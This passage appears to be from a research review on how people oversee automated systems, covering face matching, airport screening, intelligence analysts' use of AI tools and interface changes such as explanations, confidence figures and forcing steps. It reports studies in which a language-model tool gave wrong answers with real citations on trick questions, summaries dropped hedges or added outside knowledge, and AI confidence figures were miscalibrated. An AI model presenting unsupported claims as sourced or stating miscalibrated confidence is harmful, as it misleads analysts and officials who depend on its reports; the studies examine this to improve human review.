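The published counts show that participants lost accuracy mainly by keeping their own wrong answers when the system was right. They switched to the system's answer 1,513 times when it was right and 138 times when it was wrong. But their first answer had been wrong about 3,000 times when the system was right, so they accepted only about half of the available corrections (in the notation of the officer's example, a was about 0.5). Cases where the system was right and the participant wrong were also seven to ten times as common as the reverse. At that ratio, even a participant who rejected every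 wrong output when her own first answer was right would have had to accept about nine in ten of the corrections to beat the system.

Participants also could not have used their confidence as the officer did. When they said they were "definitely" sure of their first answer, they were right 73.9 percent of the time, still far less often than the system. As a group, they had no category of cases in which it made sense to overrule the system.

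The faces had disappeared by the time the system's answer came up, which made the task harder than it is for an officer at a desk, who can look again. The participants were also members of the public. But Carragher and Hancock had found the same shortfall in earlier work, and Hua and colleagues cite an experiment in which people failed to reach 100 percent accuracy even with a system that was always right.

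A person and a system may do better together when the person is more skilled. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people who were more accurate on their own tended to do better with a system's help. This fits the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. It also suggests that average results for novices don't reliably predict how well the specialist examiners in Australia could do with the same software, though few researchers have tested such specialists while showing them an algorithm's answer.

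Impostors are also much rarer at a real border than in these tests, where half of the pairs usually show different people. Software could help there, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, while an algorithm's threshold stays where the agency set it. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* found that software helped people when mismatches were rare but could also bias them.

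### Screening bags

Studies of baggage screening have more often used professionals. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) gave 122 airport security screeners a simulated X-ray task with an automated explosives detector and varied the detector's reliability.

When screeners did well without help, they were confident and the detector added little. When they did poorly, a detector that was good at separating explosives from harmless items helped a lot, as one would expect if a system helps most where it is more accurate than the person. The screeners still had to act on its alarms, however.

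Whether screeners acted on the detector's alarms depended on what share of them were right. In one condition, the detector gave a false alarm on 20 percent of harmless bags, and only 30 percent of its alarms were right. Screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on targets that were hard to see, where they most needed help.

This problem is likely to be worse at real checkpoints. A detector with that false-alarm rate could be right in 30 percent of its alarms only if at least 8 percent of the bags in the test contained a target. Bombs are far rarer than that in airport luggage, so screeners there have even more reason to dismiss alarms.

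The airport may still have good reason to keep a screener, because without one to dismiss the detector's false alarms, staff would have to open one in five harmless bags. The screener saves most of that work but also causes some targets to be missed. Hua and colleagues note that baggage-screening teams, like face-matching teams, have been less accurate than the automated system alone.

In another baggage experiment, novices gained more from a decision aid than experienced screeners did. The researchers thought the experts mainly used it to confirm decisions they had already made, while novices used it as a guide. An expert who decides first keeps her judgement independent of the system, which helps the two together do better than either alone, but she gains little from the system if she ignores it when it disagrees with her.

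In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied airport screeners whose system sometimes marked the wrong part of a bag. Such a miscue can mislead even a careful screener. She checks the marked area, finds a bottle of shampoo and clears the bag, missing a real threat in another corner. An agency that scored only whether the system had raised an alarm would count this as a success for the system and a mistake by the screener.

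### Averaging two separate judgements

If people are poor at deciding when to defer to the system, an agency can take that decision away from them with a method researchers call fusion. The person and the system each judge the case without seeing the other's answer, and a fixed formula combines the two answers.

Fusion doesn't improve accuracy when the officer and the system each give only a yes or no. If they disagree, the best rule is always to use the system's answer, which gives 90 percent accuracy, the same as the system alone. Fusion needs answers on a scale, such as "probably the same person" from the officer and a similarity score from the software, so that an officer's confident answer can outweigh a borderline score.

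Averaging works because each judgement is partly signal and partly noise. The signal points both judges in the same direction, while independent noise often points them in opposite directions and partly cancels out. Signal detection theory gives the size of the gain if the noise follows bell curves. An accuracy of 80 percent on a two-choice task corresponds to a sensitivity of 1.7 standard deviations, and 90 percent to 2.6. The best weighted average of the two has a sensitivity of

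√(1.7² + 2.6²) = 3.1

which corresponds to an accuracy of about 94 percent. A plain average with equal weights would reach 93 percent. The coin-tossing officer got 85 percent from the same two sources.

Letting the officer make the final decision wastes information in two ways. First, seeing the system's answer moves her own judgement towards it, as in the Maryland experiment, so her judgement partly repeats that answer. Second, she decides by intuition how much weight to give the system, while a formula can base the weights on the officer's and the system's track records. Hua's participants knew that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time but acted on only half of its corrections.

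Experimental evidence supports combining a person's independent judgement with a system's. According to Howard and colleagues, a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues of forensic examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms found gains from combining an examiner's independent decision with an algorithm's. Berger and colleagues, who are otherwise careful about when people and AI do better together, call the statistical benefit of combining independent judgements "well documented".

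*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) considers teams in which the person is worse on average than the machine, including a task where language models beat people at predicting the results of neuroscience studies. The first condition it sets for a successful team is calibration, meaning that judges are right more often when they say they are more confident. If an officer marks every answer "definitely", the formula can't use those ratings to tell which answers deserve more weight.

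The person also has to be accurate enough to improve the result. Hua's participants were right 65.3 percent of the time and the system 92.3 percent. The best weighted average of their judgments would reach 93.0 percent, a gain of less than one point over the system alone, while an equal average would fall to 90 percent. A person who was right 90 percent of the time would raise the result to about 97 percent. These figures assume that the person and the system make independent errors, but Howard and colleagues warn that the same features of a face may mislead both people and algorithms.

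Fusion therefore suits an agency with skilled examiners, software that produces a score, and enough time to have both assess every case. Suspected passport fraud is a good candidate. At an airport desk, the officer would have to record an opinion before seeing the system's score. In passenger targeting, fusion is impossible for most travellers because there is no human judgement to average with the software's score.

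### When the reviewer sees only the alerts

In a targeting centre, the system screens first and the analyst sees only what it flags. Without the system, an analyst would need 50,000 hours to spend three minutes on each of the million travellers in the courier example, which is impractical. The useful comparison is therefore between an analyst working with the system and an agency that examines everyone the system flags.

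That agency would stop 90 couriers and 9,999 ordinary travellers. With the careful reviewer, it would stop 81 couriers and about 500 ordinary travellers. She can only remove people from the list, so the pair can never catch more couriers than the system alone. Her review helps by sparing about 9,500 ordinary travellers an examination.

Whether a person and a system do better together depends on how the agency weighs missed couriers against needless examinations. Compared with examining everyone the system flags, the pair misses 9 more couriers but makes 9,499 fewer needless examinations, or about 1,055 fewer for each extra courier missed. For cocaine, most people would probably accept that. If the system were looking for bombs, they might prefer to examine everyone it flagged.

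The same calculation can show when a reviewer has become too dismissive. After her criterion shifted, the careful reviewer sent 63 couriers and about 80 ordinary travellers for examination. Compared with before the shift, she saved the airport only about 23 examinations for each additional courier she let through.

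## What do intelligence analysts need before they rely on a system?

Before they rely on a system, intelligence analysts want to be able to trace its output to the original sources and defend it to other people. An accuracy figure helps them less than it helps a border reviewer, because many of their questions have no known answer to compare the output with. Researchers have studied this mostly by asking analysts, a few dozen in all, so the evidence is better on what analysts ask for than on what would improve their judgements.

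### How analysis differs from clearing alerts

Ruth is an invented analyst at a defence ministry. Software alerts her that three oil tankers switched off their location transmitters near the same port in one week. Like a targeting officer checking a hit, she can open the tracking records and confirm that the signals stopped. But the minister's office wants to know whether a country under sanctions is selling oil through that port. A port agent says the ships were waiting for repairs. A satellite image shows two hulls side by side, and a newspaper quotes an unnamed official who blames smugglers. Ruth has to write her report by Friday, and she may never find out which explanation is right.

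*Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis*, a 2023 guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, compares analysts to detectives who link fingerprints with patterns of behaviour. Analysts try to explain why something is happening and, if they can, predict what will happen next.

*Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022) starts from a common model in which analysts work in two loops. In the first, they search for information, filter it and file it. In the second, they draw inferences from the file and form hypotheses. Software has long helped with the searching, and other tools help analysts compare finished hypotheses, usually in a table that shows which evidence supports which explanation. Ruth's table might have one column for repairs and one for smuggling. The step in between, thinking of the explanations,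 happens mostly in her head, so colleagues can't inspect it and trainees can't learn from it.

Someone else then acts on the result, usually without seeing the evidence. Toniolo and colleagues cite the British inquiry into the Iraq war, which asked whether official statements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction had conveyed more certainty than the intelligence justified. Instructors now use the case to train analysts. An analyst who had learned from it would give a minister a system's conclusion only if they could say how certain the conclusion was and why.

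### Someone will ask how you know

Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), interviewed seven experienced defence analysts but excluded one interview because that analyst had a very different role. The other six worked on subjects such as cyber threats, shipping and terrorist groups. Each described one memorable task from start to finish. A researcher turned each account into a diagram of the decisions, which the analyst could then correct.

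The analysts' work often began before anyone had asked a clear question. They noticed a change from the usual pattern, or had to work out what a customer already knew and really wanted to know. They then followed a hunch, looked for ways to test it and asked colleagues to challenge the result. Four of the six mentioned such challenges, and they found gaps in a hypothesis by defending it aloud. Four also described keeping an audit trail from the finished product back to the source reports.

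Analysts will struggle to use a system in this routine if nobody can inspect its reasoning. If Ruth writes that smuggling is "likely" because a program rated it so, her colleague will first ask about the program, and she won't be able to answer. Hepenstal and colleagues conclude that experts must be able to examine and challenge how a system reached its output. However, they inferred this from interviews about past analysis tasks, not about AI tools.

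Toniolo and colleagues asked six other analysts, from the UK and the US, what makes an analysis robust. One wanted an "audit trail of the conclusion and how it was developed". Another wanted assurance that critical reviewers had found the data, assumptions and method sound. But three of the six emphasised the amount of data or detail, so the analysts didn't all mean the same thing by "robust".

All six did agree that tracking provenance, meaning where each piece of information came from and who has handled it since, is very important. One explained that a single piece of information can reach an analyst in several versions and look like several separate pieces. Suppose Ruth starts with a 25 percent belief that the port is handling sanctioned oil, and that a report of a transfer is three times as likely to reach her if this is true as if it is false. One report should raise her belief to 50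 percent, a second independent one to 75 percent and a third to 90 percent. If all three repeat the same unnamed official, her belief should stay at 50 percent. When a summary tool gives her the line "three reports indicate smuggling", she needs the provenance to check whether the reports came from separate sources.

### Trust in the people behind the system

Analysts also judge a system by who built it and who supplies its data. Participants in laboratory experiments such as Horowitz and Kahn's can rarely do this.

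Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reanalysed 30 incidents, described by 29 US intelligence professionals, in which the participant had gained or lost trust in an AI system at work. Dorton and Harper had collected the incidents for an earlier study, where the most common factors were the system's performance and how well users could understand it. In the reanalysis, Dorton looked for cases where other people's dealings with the system had changed the participant's trust, and found 27.

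| What other people did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Involved users or subject experts in building the system, or failed to | 10 |
| Labelled or selected its data well or badly | 7 |
| Confirmed or disputed its output independently | 4 |
| Lost the knowledge needed to spot its errors | 2 |
| Misused its output, or used it in ways the participant couldn't see | 2 |
| Provided technical help nearby | 1 |
| Provided no way to report problems to the developers | 1 |

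In one of the data cases, analysts had labelled examples for the system to learn from. They could not record how confident they were or answer "I don't know", and some were better at the job than others. The participant knew how the examples had been made and lost trust in the system as a result. An accuracy score that measured agreement with the same labels would not have reassured this person much.

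In another case, the system produced a number long before the analysts, who needed a month or more to find the answer. By then people had "already latched on to the AI output", and the analysts had to tell them that they were wrong and would have to admit it to their bosses. The analysts offered a range instead, which was more honest than a single figure but less satisfying. Border reviewers seldom have this problem, because their agency usually waits for them before it acts on an alert.

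A third participant didn't know whether the system had missed something or had flagged it to a person who then disregarded it. Without a record of overrides, a user in this position can't tell software errors from human ones, and so can't learn how much to trust the software.

One incident could include several cases, so the 27 cases can't be read as 27 of the 30 incidents. Memorable incidents are also a poor guide to ordinary days, when people use a system without thinking about trust. Dorton cautions that badly labelled data might be a sign of poor performance, and so an ordinary reason for distrust. He adds that some of the cases may concern whether a system suited the work more than whether people trusted it.

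The case for involving users has some outside support. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence* describes a 2022 report on human-machine teaming by CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre. After consulting stakeholders, CETaS concluded that machine learning could help analysts sort and prioritise large volumes of information, but that whoever introduces it needs to understand the conditions in which analysts work. The consultations gathered informed opinion but didn't measure whether analysts make better use of systems their colleagues helped design.

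### Time, and the reading that makes an expert

Recording the reasoning behind a judgement takes time. Toniolo and colleagues built a prototype called CISpaces, in which an analyst draws a diagram of the evidence and the inferences drawn from it. The software works out which hypotheses can still be accepted given the objections in the diagram, and it records provenance. Ruth could draw a line from the satellite image to "the ships transferred oil" and attach the objection that ships also moor side by side for repairs. The software would then stop treating the transfer as established unless she answered the objection.

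The analysts liked the idea that colleagues could see each other's reasoning, but they were less sure they would have time for it. One thought that drawing the diagrams would take ten times as long as the current method, "and time is the one thing that analysts don't have". Another suggested using the tool for training instead. Several thought it would be more useful in long-term strategic work, where an extra day matters less.

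Automation can cause the opposite problem by saving analysts time they should have spent reading. Hepenstal and colleagues give the example of a program that extracts names and places from reports and puts them in a database, so that nobody needs to read the reports. Ruth noticed the tankers' behaviour was odd because she has read about that port every week for years and knows what is normal there. A newcomer who had only queried the database might not recognise the next unusual event, or know which of the program's entries to doubt. Hepenstal and colleagues suggest displays that would let analysts keep building this background knowledge, but did not test any.

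Two of Dorton's cases suggest that the worry is realistic. In both, participants lost trust in a system because their colleagues had come to depend on it and could no longer recognise its errors. If this is common, human review could weaken without anyone intending it, as reviewers who learned the work without the system are replaced by people who learned it from the system's output.

### Explaining an output to a customer

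An explanation that satisfies a software engineer may be useless to Ruth. If she asks why the program flagged the tankers, "the model gave a high weight to feature 14" doesn't help her defend anything. *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis* (Baber, McCormick and Apperley, 2021) treats an explanation as a way for two parties to reach common ground, which means agreeing on which features of a situation matter and why. The report is for CREST, a British research centre partly funded by the security and intelligence agencies.

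It separates three levels of relevance. A "cluster" is a group of features that tend to occur together, such as a lost signal, a change in a ship's draught and a visit to this port. A "belief" is a reason why they occur together, such as the crew wanting to hide an oil transfer. A "policy" justifies the belief and links it to an action, such as ordering another satellite image before the ships leave.

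Most alert systems offer at most the first level, so the analyst has to supply the reason and decide what follows from it. The program may still be useful, as long as Ruth and her readers know that the belief is hers. Otherwise, they might assume that the software found evidence of smuggling when it only found the cluster.

Baber and colleagues also recommend that explanations suit the audience and allow questions. Ruth needs to know which tracking records the program used, while the minister's office may need to know only that the evidence is circumstantial and that a new image is due on Thursday. In a shorter article, *Why are you telling me that?*, Baber argues that an explanation should cover the consequences of a decision as well as how the system reached it. This reasonably describes what analysts have to do for their customers. However, an explanation may not improve a decision. In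 Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison of experiments, showing people one made no significant difference.

### How far do six analysts speak for the rest?

The studies used different methods but agree on several points. Analysts in more than one study wanted to be able to trace a conclusion back to its sources and test it against someone else's judgement. Some analysts in both Dorton's and Toniolo's studies worried about the quality of the system's inputs.

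The samples are too small to say how common these views are. If only 61 percent of all analysts thought provenance very important, six analysts picked at random would still all hold that view about one time in twenty. The real uncertainty is greater because these analysts were not a random sample. They had permission to talk and were willing to take part in research about new tools.

Toniolo and colleagues gave six people a standard questionnaire about accepting new technology, which assumes that people find a system more useful if it is easier to use. In their results, ease of use and an expected improvement in the quality of the analysis were both associated with lower usefulness. They attribute this odd pattern to the small sample and treat it with caution.

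The analysts also never used CISpaces. They watched a ten-minute video and then answered 35 multiple-choice and 17 open questions. Their answers were mostly favourable, and the paper concludes that the methods may improve performance in intelligence analysis. But answers given after a video can show only that analysts expect a tool to help, and they may find otherwise when they use it.

### Turning analytic standards into a checklist

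US intelligence agencies judge analysts' reports by nine standards, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015). A group of researchers and officials has turned these into a checklist for AI systems, with a score from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) for each standard (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021, *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*). The last column of the table below gives invented examples for a tool that summarises reports for Ruth.

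| Standard | What a report should do | What a summary tool might do |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of its sources | Say that the smuggling claim rests on one unnamed official |
| Uncertainty | Explain how sure its judgements are | Point out that no image shows a hose between the ships |
| Distinguishing | Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Link each fact to a report and label its own inferences |
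| Alternatives | Present other explanations | Mention repairs as well as smuggling |
| Customer relevance | Address what the customer needs to know | Answer the question about sanctions |
| Logical argumentation | Reason clearly from evidence to conclusion | Avoid jumping from "signal lost" to "smuggling" |
| Consistency | Explain changes from earlier judgements | Note that last month's summary said "unlikely" |
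| Accuracy | Make clear, precise judgements | Write "likely" instead of "more likely than before" |
| Visualisation | Use images where they help | Map the places where the signals stopped |

Blasch and colleagues describe how a text summariser could earn a "good" rating for distinguishing. It would show how many reports a summary came from and link to them, and its documentation would explain the choice of data and the type of model. The same tool would rate poorly on alternatives if it offered only one set of topics and summaries when the data were thin or noisy enough to support others. Their three worked examples are illustrations based on earlier user tests, not new experiments.

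The scorecard's standards for a system are the same ones a senior analyst applies to a junior one, so agencies can adopt it more easily than a list of abstract principles such as fairness and reliability. But nearly all the standards concern how a judgement is supported and presented. Even "accuracy", as Blasch and colleagues describe it, is largely about stating a probability clearly enough that readers can't misunderstand it. A tool could therefore score well and still often be wrong, just as a clear and well-sourced report can reach a false conclusion.

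The standards suit some tools better than others. A standard about changes from earlier judgements barely applies to a face matcher, which compares two pictures. Blasch and colleagues accept that a system built for one function probably won't meet all nine standards. An agency that added up the scores without allowing for this could prefer a mediocre tool with many features to an accurate one with few.

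### Did a better score mean better decisions?

In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2024), Salehi, Ba and colleagues, including Blasch and Sung, tested the scorecard with 177 subject-matter experts. They built two simulated tools, each in a version with features designed to earn high scores and a version with only the minimum needed for the task. They tried to keep both versions equally usable and engaging, so that participants would not prefer one just because it was more pleasant.

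One tool summarised and sorted documents. Participants had about an hour to read news from an invented city, identify any terrorist threat and write a 250-word report on it. The other tool compared a face with an identity photo and labelled the pair a match or a mismatch. Participants checked 80 pairs of faces in about half an hour. Afterwards, they scored their tool on the nine standards and filled in questionnaires about trust.

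The richer versions generally received higher scores, and people who gave a tool a higher score also trusted it more. However, Salehi and colleagues warn that a higher score may not mean the person and the tool perform better together. They leave open whether the scorecard is related to calibrated trust, which they call "appropriate" trust.

The link between scores and trust is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people provided both. Someone who enjoyed using a tool might rate it highly on every questionnaire, regardless of what it had told them about its sources.

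The face matcher shows why more trust could do harm. Its algorithm was right 95 percent of the time on ordinary test data but only about 56 percent of the time on the difficult database that supplied most of the hard pairs. Much of that database consisted of photos of siblings. With two possible answers, 56 percent is little better than guessing. Participants were not told this in advance. A richer display that made them trust the tool more on those pairs would have made their decisions worse, unless it also helped them see which pairs were hard.

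An agency can still use the scorecard to identify what information a tool fails to give its users. It would need a separate test on cases with known answers to find out whether users should trust the information the tool provides.

### Thirty minutes with a language model

Language models, programs that generate text, can now write the kind of summary and assessment that Directive 203 was meant for. Many use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up relevant documents and then write an answer from them. A US Air Force intelligence unit considers these tools exceptionally good at producing quick overviews. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the unit also asks researchers how anyone could verify that the results are objective and traceable to their sources.

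In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested a tool of this kind on 29 German soldiers taking a master's course in intelligence and security. The soldiers had 50 news articles about the poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Western governments blamed the Syrian air force for dropping it, while Syria, Russia and Iran claimed that conventional bombs had hit a rebel store of the gas.

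The researchers randomly assigned 14 of the 29 soldiers to use a program that answered questions with references to its sources, summarised articles, and marked names, places and dates. The other 15 had the same screen with a keyword search and the opening words of each paragraph. Both groups had 25 minutes to answer questions for a commander and 5 minutes to judge how likely various statements were. Seven experienced military analysts answered the same questions without AI or a time limit, and the researchers treated their answers as correct.

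The soldiers with AI scored higher overall and did clearly better on questions with short factual answers, such as who controlled the town. On questions that called for a longer argument, the difference was not statistically significant. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as the information becomes more complex and ambiguous. This would limit how much the tool could help Ruth, who has more trouble deciding whether to believe the port agent's statement than finding it. However, a sample of 29 could easily miss a moderate benefit on the harder questions, and both groups were running out of time by the end.

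The AI group's estimates of likelihood were also closer to the experts'. For example, nearly all the experts thought it very unlikely that the attackers had used a different gas. The soldiers with AI mostly agreed, while those without it settled on "unlikely". But the AI group was no more confident in its judgements, though Nitzl and colleagues had expected it to be. They suggest that time pressure lowered its confidence. Another explanation is that participants had to base their confidence on the quality of the available information. Both groups had the same 50 articles, so by that measure they should have been equally confident.

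Two of the questions were trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the later US strike on a Syrian airfield, and the answer was none. The other asked for signs of an explosion that had released no gas, and there weren't any. The AI search got both wrong. Nitzl and colleagues explain that the model always finds some passage that could answer the question. For the first question, it could use an article listing the governments that *supported* the strike. The tool would then present a wrong answer with a reference to a real article, and a user who only checked that the article existed would accept the answer.

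Participants seem to have judged the features by the errors they could see. Three had planned to use the name-marking feature to find relevant articles but gave up because it made mistakes such as labelling people as places. Participants rated the summaries highest, at 4.2 out of 5. The summaries may have been the better feature, but an omission from a summary is also much harder to notice than a mislabelled name.

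The experiment by Nitzl and colleagues shows that AI helped people find more answers in a fixed time, not that it helped them reach expert quality sooner. The researchers suggest that AI saves time because the experts took an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes and the AI group took 30 minutes, but the soldiers without AI also took 30 minutes. The choice of articles may also have favoured the AI. All 50 contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", including the one-third that had nothing to do with the attack, so the most obvious keywords couldn't separate relevant articles from irrelevant ones.

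The journal received the paper in December 2024, so the tool is at least two model generations old. Newer models may be better at reporting that the sources contain no answer and at handling the argumentative questions. The traps are worth repeating with any new tool because they take little effort to write and test something a polished demonstration would not reveal.

### Why a paragraph is harder to check than a score

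Processors in Hall's targeting centre learned from hundreds of matches that a match score of 91 was worthless. Users can learn how often a score is right because it means roughly the same thing each time. This is harder with a paragraph about tankers, because each paragraph is new, contains many claims, and reads just as smoothly when a claim is false.

The errors also take different amounts of work to find. If a tool cites a report that doesn't exist, Ruth will find out as soon as she looks for it. If the report exists but doesn't support the claim, she has to read the passage. A summary that leaves out the source's "possibly" is even harder to catch, because the rest of it matches the source. Checking citations won't reveal reports that the tool ignored.

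Language models can also add things they learned in training. When Nitzl and colleagues tried different settings for the summaries, they found that too much outside knowledge got in. These additions may well be true, but under the Directive's standard for distinguishing, Ruth has to know which statements came from the reports, and she can't tell when a sentence mixes reported information with outside knowledge.

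An invented example can show how much time this takes. Ruth has 12 reports to summarize. Reading them takes 5 minutes each and writing the summary takes 30 minutes, for a total of 90 minutes. If a tool instead gives her a summary with 25 claims, each with a citation, she can read it in 5 minutes. Finding a cited passage and comparing it with the claim takes her 2 minutes, or half a minute if she has already read the report.

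| How Ruth works | Minutes | Errors she could find |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the reports and writes the summary herself | 90 | – |
| Reads the tool's summary and accepts it | 5 | Only what looks wrong to her |
| Checks every claim against its citation | 55 | Also false or distorted claims |
| Reads all the reports, then checks every claim | 78 | Also omissions |

The tool appears to save Ruth 85 minutes, but it saves only 35 if she checks the citations and 12 if she also checks for omissions. These savings may still be worthwhile, and they would grow if the tool searched thousands of reports that Ruth could never read. But nobody could then check for omissions in this way, so she would have to rely on earlier tests of how much the tool tends to miss.

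Checking only a few claims works badly when errors are rare. Suppose 2 percent of claims are wrong, independently of one another. Then about 40 percent of summaries with 25 claims contain at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁵). If a summary has exactly one error and Ruth checks five claims at random, she has a one-in-five chance of finding it. She can do better by checking the claims her conclusion depends on, if she can tell which they are.

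Even an analyst who checks everything will come across a wrong claim only about once in 100 minutes of checking. People searching for targets this rare tend to miss them. As the tool improves, she becomes more likely to stop checking carefully, and the remaining errors will probably be the hardest to tell from true claims.

### Who vouches for the tool?

One response is to have specialists test tools in advance so that each analyst doesn't have to. CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study for the UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, examined how to present "AI-enriched intelligence" to senior officials. The term covers insights that come wholly or partly from machine learning, including language models. Over seven months, the researchers consulted people in assessment bodies, intelligence agencies and other departments.

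Tsolova (2024), of the technology trade association techUK, describes one of the study's recommendations, a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in analysis and assessment. To pass, a model would need to meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and have a record of its known biases and what its developers had done about them. Each organisation would then test whether the system suited a particular problem, using a procedure that the programme also accredited.

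The division makes sense, because a model that summarises English news well may fail on intercepted messages full of slang. A test on similar material could give Ruth a real error rate to replace the invented one in the example above. She could use it to decide how many claims to check and quote it when her head of section asks how she knows, but she couldn't use it to establish whether this week's sentence about the tankers is true.

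## Which changes to the work improve reviewers' decisions?

No single change reliably makes reviewers better at both accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Links to the original records help people find a system's errors, and prompts to think make them follow fewer wrong outputs. But several changes that stop people from following wrong outputs also make them reject more correct ones, and most take time. Nearly all the experiments used volunteers, so we can only partly guess how much the same changes would help a border analyst.

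### Explanations

Designers add explanations so that reviewers can notice bad reasoning and reject the output. If the reasons for Marta's hit included "one-way ticket", an analyst could see her return flight and know that the rule had misclassified the booking. But the analyst has to read the reasons and have something to compare them with. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people often skip this check and treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

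Explanations can make people trust a program's wrong answers more. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), 165 people rated an image-recognition program's classifications. They rated wrong classifications as more correct when they were shown similar examples as explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a 2025 experiment in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or with explanations that contained contradictions.

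*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares retrieved relevant passages with explanations by a language model as aids for people checking an AI's answers against a document. Both aids made checking faster without reducing accuracy overall. But compared with people who had only the document, those with explanations accepted more answers and missed more errors, while those with passages accepted fewer answers. For lists and summaries, accuracy was slightly lower with either aid than with the document alone.

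A source passage gives the reviewer evidence that the model didn't write. If the model has made an error, its own explanation will usually support that error. For a targeting hit, the equivalent evidence is a link from each condition to the airline's record and to the seizures that justify the condition. A learned rule's conditions can be linked to the record, but often not to seizures.

A more transparent computer aid can even lead to worse decisions, as it did in a visual search experiment by Melina Kunar, Giovanni Montana and Derrick Watson, described in the Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*. Few researchers have tested explanations in anything like border work. *Sage Advice?* (2021), by Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, studied them in spam detection.

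### Stated confidence

Reviewers can use a confidence figure to decide which outputs to doubt if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs marked "80 percent" are right 80 percent of the time. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effects of poor calibration. Their 126 participants chose which of three places a city photo came from, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence figure, and answered again. The AI was right 70 percent of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence differed between groups.

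| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Participants lost about two-fifths of the benefit when the AI was either overconfident or underconfident. Only a little over a quarter of those with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that miscalibrated examples lower people's trust and reduce the performance of person and system in the long run.

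Researchers disagree about whether well-calibrated confidence figures help. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), the figures helped people follow the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong, while written and visual explanations made no significant difference. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who saw the AI's confidence followed fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones, and their performance did not improve.

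A confidence figure that is calibrated in the laboratory can also be badly wrong at an airport. Suppose developers test the courier system, which flags 90 percent of couriers and 1 percent of other travellers, on a sample in which half the travellers are couriers. There, 99 percent of its alerts are right, so the label "99 percent confident" is accurate. At the airport, where couriers are much rarer, fewer than 1 percent of its alerts are right. An agency therefore has to calibrate the figure on its own travellers, and it can do that only if it records how earlier cases ended.

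### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think, such as a checklist or a required pause. Buçinca and colleagues tested three with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI found that ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer before seeing them.

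| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct choices on meals where the AI was wrong, but participants without AI still did much better on those meals. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another.

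Overall accuracy barely changed because participants also did slightly worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that, with the forcing steps, they found the right ingredient in about 67 percent of those meals, compared with 72 percent when they saw the suggestion immediately. If the AI had been wrong in only one meal in 20 and people had reacted the same way, the forcing steps would have lowered overall accuracy by nearly 4 points. Forcing steps therefore suit a system that is often wrong in ways the reviewer can detect.

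Participants found the designs with forcing steps more complex. In general, the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong, so an agency that chose its software by a staff satisfaction survey could pick the wrong one. People who enjoy hard thinking gained more from forcing steps. When the AI was wrong, the steps raised their share of fully correct answers, including the best replacement, from 2 to 11 percent. Everyone else's share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be due to chance. In a later experiment described in the 2026 review, three interventions each reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally failed to make people's reliance more appropriate.

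*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) presents a model in which checking takes effort, so a rational person may accept the AI's answer even when her own would be better. Suppose an officer is right 80 percent of the time if she checks and the system is right 75 percent of the time. If an error causes her 10 units of trouble, checking saves her half a unit on average (0.05 × 10). She won't bother if the check itself is one unit of trouble. The paper proposes paying a bonus for independent decisions.

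Dismissing a hit is usually the easiest option in a targeting centre, and a prompt that appears only when an analyst wants to refer a traveller would make dismissal even more attractive. The prompt should therefore also appear when the analyst clears someone. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether this would work, because its forcing steps were meant to stop people from accepting suggestions.

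### Judging before seeing the output

If a reviewer records her own judgement first, the system's answer can't influence it. *First Impressions* (2026) tested the effect of the order of evidence, using consumer reviews. An AI summary moved people's opinions more when they saw it before customers' reviews than after them. The customers' reviews had the same influence in either order.

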